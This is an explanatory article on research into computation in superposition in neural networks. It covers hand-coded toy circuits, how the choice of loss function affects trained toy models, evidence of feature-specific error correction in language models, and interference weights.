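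The prediction is extrapolated from one construction rather than proved. The analysis covers plain ReLU networks and leaves out attention, which moves information between words in a language model, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Linsefors and Bushnaq thought layer normalisation, or the softmax function used in attention, might offer another way to reduce noise, but they hadn't investigated this.

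The calculation also affects how to test the theory. Since the largest error first appears in layer 2, a toy network with only one computing layer does not have to suppress it, and may learn a solution that would fail in a deeper network. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the toy network's inputs to imitate the interference that a later layer would receive.

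## Tests in small networks and what they suggest about language models, June 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested their construction by hand-coding the weights of a network with 1,000 neurons per layer so that it contained 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. Without superposition, a network of that width can hold only 250 such circuits.

### Rotating arrows in superposition

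Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional arrow of length 1 five times, by an angle that differs from circuit to circuit. A plain rotation turns a small arrow into an equally small one, so inactive circuits would pass on all their noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator, a number that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't, and made the rotation conditional on it. Two of the four neurons carry the arrow. The other two refresh the on-indicator at every layer with the two-neuron rounding function from the previous section, which removes errors of up to ¼.

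The on-indicators all work in the same way, so the weights of different circuits were correlated, contrary to one of the assumptions from June. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore had to embed the average of the circuits' weights separately from the differences between them.

They used six copies of each circuit neuron and measured how far each arrow ended up from its correct position. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the mean.

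| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The error formula worked well while the errors were small. It predicts that the mean squared error grows linearly with depth, but in the deeper layers the error grew faster.

The cause is a chain reaction that Linsefors and Bushnaq call a "seizure". When noise is low, each active circuit uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, and nearly all the others are at zero. Each neuron serves about 13 circuits and adds up their inputs to it. If the on-indicator of an inactive circuit is off by more than ¼, the rounding no longer removes the error. Neurons that should be at zero then switch on and let more noise through, which switches on more neurons.

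Linsefors wrote in a comment that the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. With 557 circuits, the value is about 0.009. Getting below 0.004 in a network of this size requires T to be below 250, the number of circuits that fit without superposition. Superposition therefore helps only in a wider network. If the same threshold holds at a width of 10,000, which Linsefors could not test on her laptop, the network could run up to 25,000 circuits of width four, compared with 2,500 without superposition.

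A commenter suggested identifying the active circuits early, before noise builds up, and preserving that information through the later layers. Linsefors agreed that copying the on-indicators forward would prevent their seizures in this task, where the same circuits stay active throughout. She and Bushnaq had avoided this shortcut because they wanted to test a general method. She expected that in a real network, which later circuits are active would depend on the results of earlier ones.

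### A construction without noise

Two weeks later, Gibson (2025) showed in *Ping pong computation in superposition* that noise is avoidable if only one circuit is active at a time. The construction divides each layer into blocks as wide as one circuit and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The circuit's activations start in the first block. A large negative bias silences every block in the next layer except the second one, and the weights between the two blocks perform the circuit's first step. The next step returns the activations to the first block, and so on.

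A network with 1,000 neurons and circuits of width four has 250 blocks, and so 62,500 ordered pairs of blocks. It can run that many circuits without error, but needs two extra layers and 258 extra neurons to track which blocks are in use. Counting parameters gives an upper limit of about 79,000 deep circuits for a network of this size, so the construction comes close to the quadratic limit without exceeding it.

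Gibson was "pretty skeptical" of any construction with noise in its intermediate layers, since neural networks can amplify small errors enormously. The rotations experiment gives some support to that view. However, the zero-error method does not directly extend to several active circuits, and it relies on an input that already identifies the right pair of blocks. A later commenter on the post pointed out a weakness in the problem itself. If the input may carry such labels, it could also encode the circuit's weights, and the network would need only a general-purpose emulator, whereas a real network would have to store those weights somewhere.

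### A trained network that only seemed to compute in superposition

Hand-coded weights show what a network could do, but not what it would learn in training. In early 2025, a small network introduced by Braun and colleagues seemed to have learned computation in superposition. It had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The trained network did better than the obvious strategy of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest.

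In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (June 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network embedded its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a bypass connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Each output so contained small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons had to correct for this mixing, which unexpectedly made the task easier.

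Bhagat and colleagues varied the strength of the mixing. Weaker mixing reduced the network's advantage over the obvious strategy, and without mixing the network did no better than that strategy. To check whether mixing had only helped the network find a good solution, they also trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. Its error immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or above.

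One commenter wrote that the result made them think this kind of training was unlikely to produce computation in superposition. Superposition does many things at low precision, but the training rewarded being close to the correct value on average. The commenter suggested a task with more discrete answers or more steps, or a loss function that "punishes outlier errors more".

### Why squared error doesn't favour superposition

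Linsefors trained small networks to hold more circuits than neurons, adding noise to the inputs as she and Bushnaq had suggested. As she had predicted, the noise made the networks use fewer neurons per circuit. She had expected a compromise, but the networks used almost as few neurons as possible and seemed unaffected by superposition.

In July 2026 she and a co-author explained why. The three colours from the first section show the effect when there are two neurons and exactly one colour is present at a time. Suppose the network stores the colours as arrows 120 degrees apart and scales its linear readouts by ⅔ to reduce interference. The readout is then ⅔ instead of 1 for the colour that is present, and −⅓ instead of 0 for each of the other two. Each error is ⅓ in size, so the squared errors sum to 3 × 1/9 = ⅓.

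If the network instead gives red and green a neuron each and ignores blue, it makes no error on two thirds of the inputs and an error of 1 on the rest, which also averages ⅓. Training on squared error therefore favors neither arrangement. With fourth powers, the first arrangement's loss is 3 × 1/81 = 1/27, while the second's is still ⅓.

Linsefors and her co-author suspected that the tie holds for every arrangement that uses all the neurons, as long as only one feature is active at a time. They were right, because with T features and D neurons, the best linear readout recovers D dimensions of the list of features exactly and loses the other T − D. The squared errors over all T possible inputs therefore add up to T − D, whatever the directions are. When several features are active, the arrangements may no longer tie exactly.

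A network trained on squared error may still end up with something like superposition by chance, depending on its starting weights. Elhage and colleagues also got superposition with squared error in 2022, but their network had a ReLU after the readout, which sets the two false readings of −⅓ to zero and so breaks the tie. Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, so the result is a warning about toy experiments rather than evidence against superposition in language models.

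### A trained network that does

The same month, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the 50-neuron experiment in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the bypass connection and used the fourth power of the error as the loss. They credited the idea of changing the loss to a comment by Bushnaq. Each of the 100 inputs was nonzero 2 percent of the time, so on average two were nonzero at once.

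With squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious strategy. The network spread its error evenly at every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

In the learned solution, each input switches on its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. The network reads each answer from roughly the same neurons that encode it, and scales all its answers down a little to limit interference. To check that the combination identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values of one input onto the neurons of another. The strongest output was always the one for the input whose neurons were used. They also built networks from combinations they designed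 themselves, using only three adjustable numbers, and the best had a loss just 12 percent higher than the trained network's.

This resembles the random, sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it fits Linsefors's expectation that each circuit would use only a small share of the neurons. But the network has only one computing layer. One question Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left for future work is whether training also finds a way to suppress noise in deeper networks.

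In May, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks and compared their average squared interference with the theoretical minimum for a linear readout. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained on the fourth power of the error were within about 0.02 percent of it.

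### Signs of error correction in language models

Establishing whether language models compute in superposition is much harder, because nobody has a list of their true features. In March 2026, LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, which indexes posts on the subject, still described the field as the study of "how (and if)" networks compute in superposition.

If a language model removes interference while keeping real signals, it should react more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

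They altered a model's activations at an early layer and measured how much the activations changed near the end. Small alterations had almost no effect, but the effect rose once they passed a threshold size. They then compared the threshold along each of two candidate feature directions with the threshold along mixtures of the two. For example, their direction for gender was the average difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

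An exponent, p, summarises the comparison. If p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of a change, after adjusting for its different sensitivity to the two directions. If p is greater than 2, a change in a mixture of the directions must be larger than a change in a pure direction to have the same effect. A model with p = 2 can't single out more directions than it has dimensions, so error correction for features in superposition requires p to be greater than 2. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

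| Directions | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting sentences | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 |

The other five models gave similar results for the contrasting sentences. But the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5 percent stronger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact feature directions and fell towards 2 for directions rotated further from them.

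They also discuss other explanations. The models may have learned a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference, or may push unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating any fixed direction as special. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature, since preliminary searches for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The experiment gives some evidence that the models meet one requirement of computation in superposition, but it doesn't show how many computations a model performs.

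The unusually large overlaps that jacob_drori found between autoencoder directions in GPT-2 seem to be common. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. All had more interference than random directions, with squared interference up to 20 percent higher. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7 percent of the minimum, so the excess probably comes from what the model has learned.

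### How many circuits a language model might contain

When they published the rotations experiment, Linsefors and Bushnaq wrote that, in their experience, it was difficult to run even about twice as many circuits as would fit without superposition. They wrote that many people they talked to seemed to think networks could easily learn "an exponentially large number of independent computations by using superposition", and they thought this intuition often came from toy models of storage.

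That makes it puzzling how language models memorise so many facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq offered two guesses. Looking up a fact may take only a few steps, which gives errors less time to accumulate. Many facts may also share a circuit. For example, a network can use one set of neurons for every question whose answer is "Paris", because it doesn't have to keep those lookups separate. A model might then have a huge number of apparent abilities but not many more independent circuits than neurons.

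Bushnaq added very early results from GPT-2 Small. After breaking its weights down into independent components, Bushnaq found that a layer rarely had more of the simplest components than neurons, "never mind neuron count squared". Much wider models probably have more circuits per neuron, but Bushnaq doubted that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. This could help interpretability, since there would be fewer circuits to understand.

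In July 2026, researchers posted a challenge on LessWrong to hand-code networks that memorise sequences. The number of facts that both their hand-coded networks and trained ones could store was roughly proportional to parameter count, though the trained networks stored more. This is consistent with parameter count limiting storage, but it doesn't show whether the facts share circuits.

By then the quadratic limit was being discussed more widely. A LessWrong post from March 2026 described language models as giant lookup tables of shallow, error-correcting circuits in superposition. In its footnotes, the post cited Hänni and colleagues' proof of polynomial growth and warned that taking the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma "too seriously" could suggest exponential growth instead. The post guessed that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety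 training might check nearly all of them.

The post contains no experiments, and several commenters accepted its description but not its conclusions about safety. Its guess is also very loose. If Linsefors and Bushnaq are right that a network can't hold more independent circuits than weights, a model with about a trillion weights can hold at most about a trillion such circuits, a thousandth of the post's guess.

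### Overlapping weights

Linsefors's work on superposition also changed Bushnaq's view of how circuits share a network, the clearest documented case of it changing another researcher's mind. In a discussion of methods for splitting up a network's weights, Bushnaq wrote that a network can plausibly add together the weights with which many circuits read their inputs. Bushnaq had once assumed that it could do the same with the weights for writing their outputs, but now called this "an incredibly noisy operation". An earlier post by Bushnaq still contained the mistake, and Bushnaq wrote that Linsefors "finally corrected me on this a couple months ago".

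Overlapping weights are also hard to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. Even if a researcher has found the correct features in two layers, calculating how they are connected gives many connections that serve no purpose, because the features overlap. These interference weights do affect the network's behaviour, but they don't help it and may make it slightly worse.

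The note illustrates this with two toy networks, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions and trained from a different random start. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a language model, interference weights and useful connections can overlap in size, so discarding all the small connections would not reliably separate the two. Removing each connection in turn and measuring the change in loss would require 100 trillion tests for ten million features. Olah and colleagues therefore compare rules of thumb that take less computation, such as how strongly a connection acts on average.

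They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights for alignment purposes, but they aren't fully convinced and ask readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting.

None of this can be traced with confidence to Linsefors's post of March 2024. Both 2026 papers by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite Hänni and colleagues and Adler and Shavit for the theory of computation in superposition. Linsefors's influence is easiest to see in her later work with Bushnaq and in discussions with other researchers. Any direct influence of the post on research with sparse autoencoders is undocumented.
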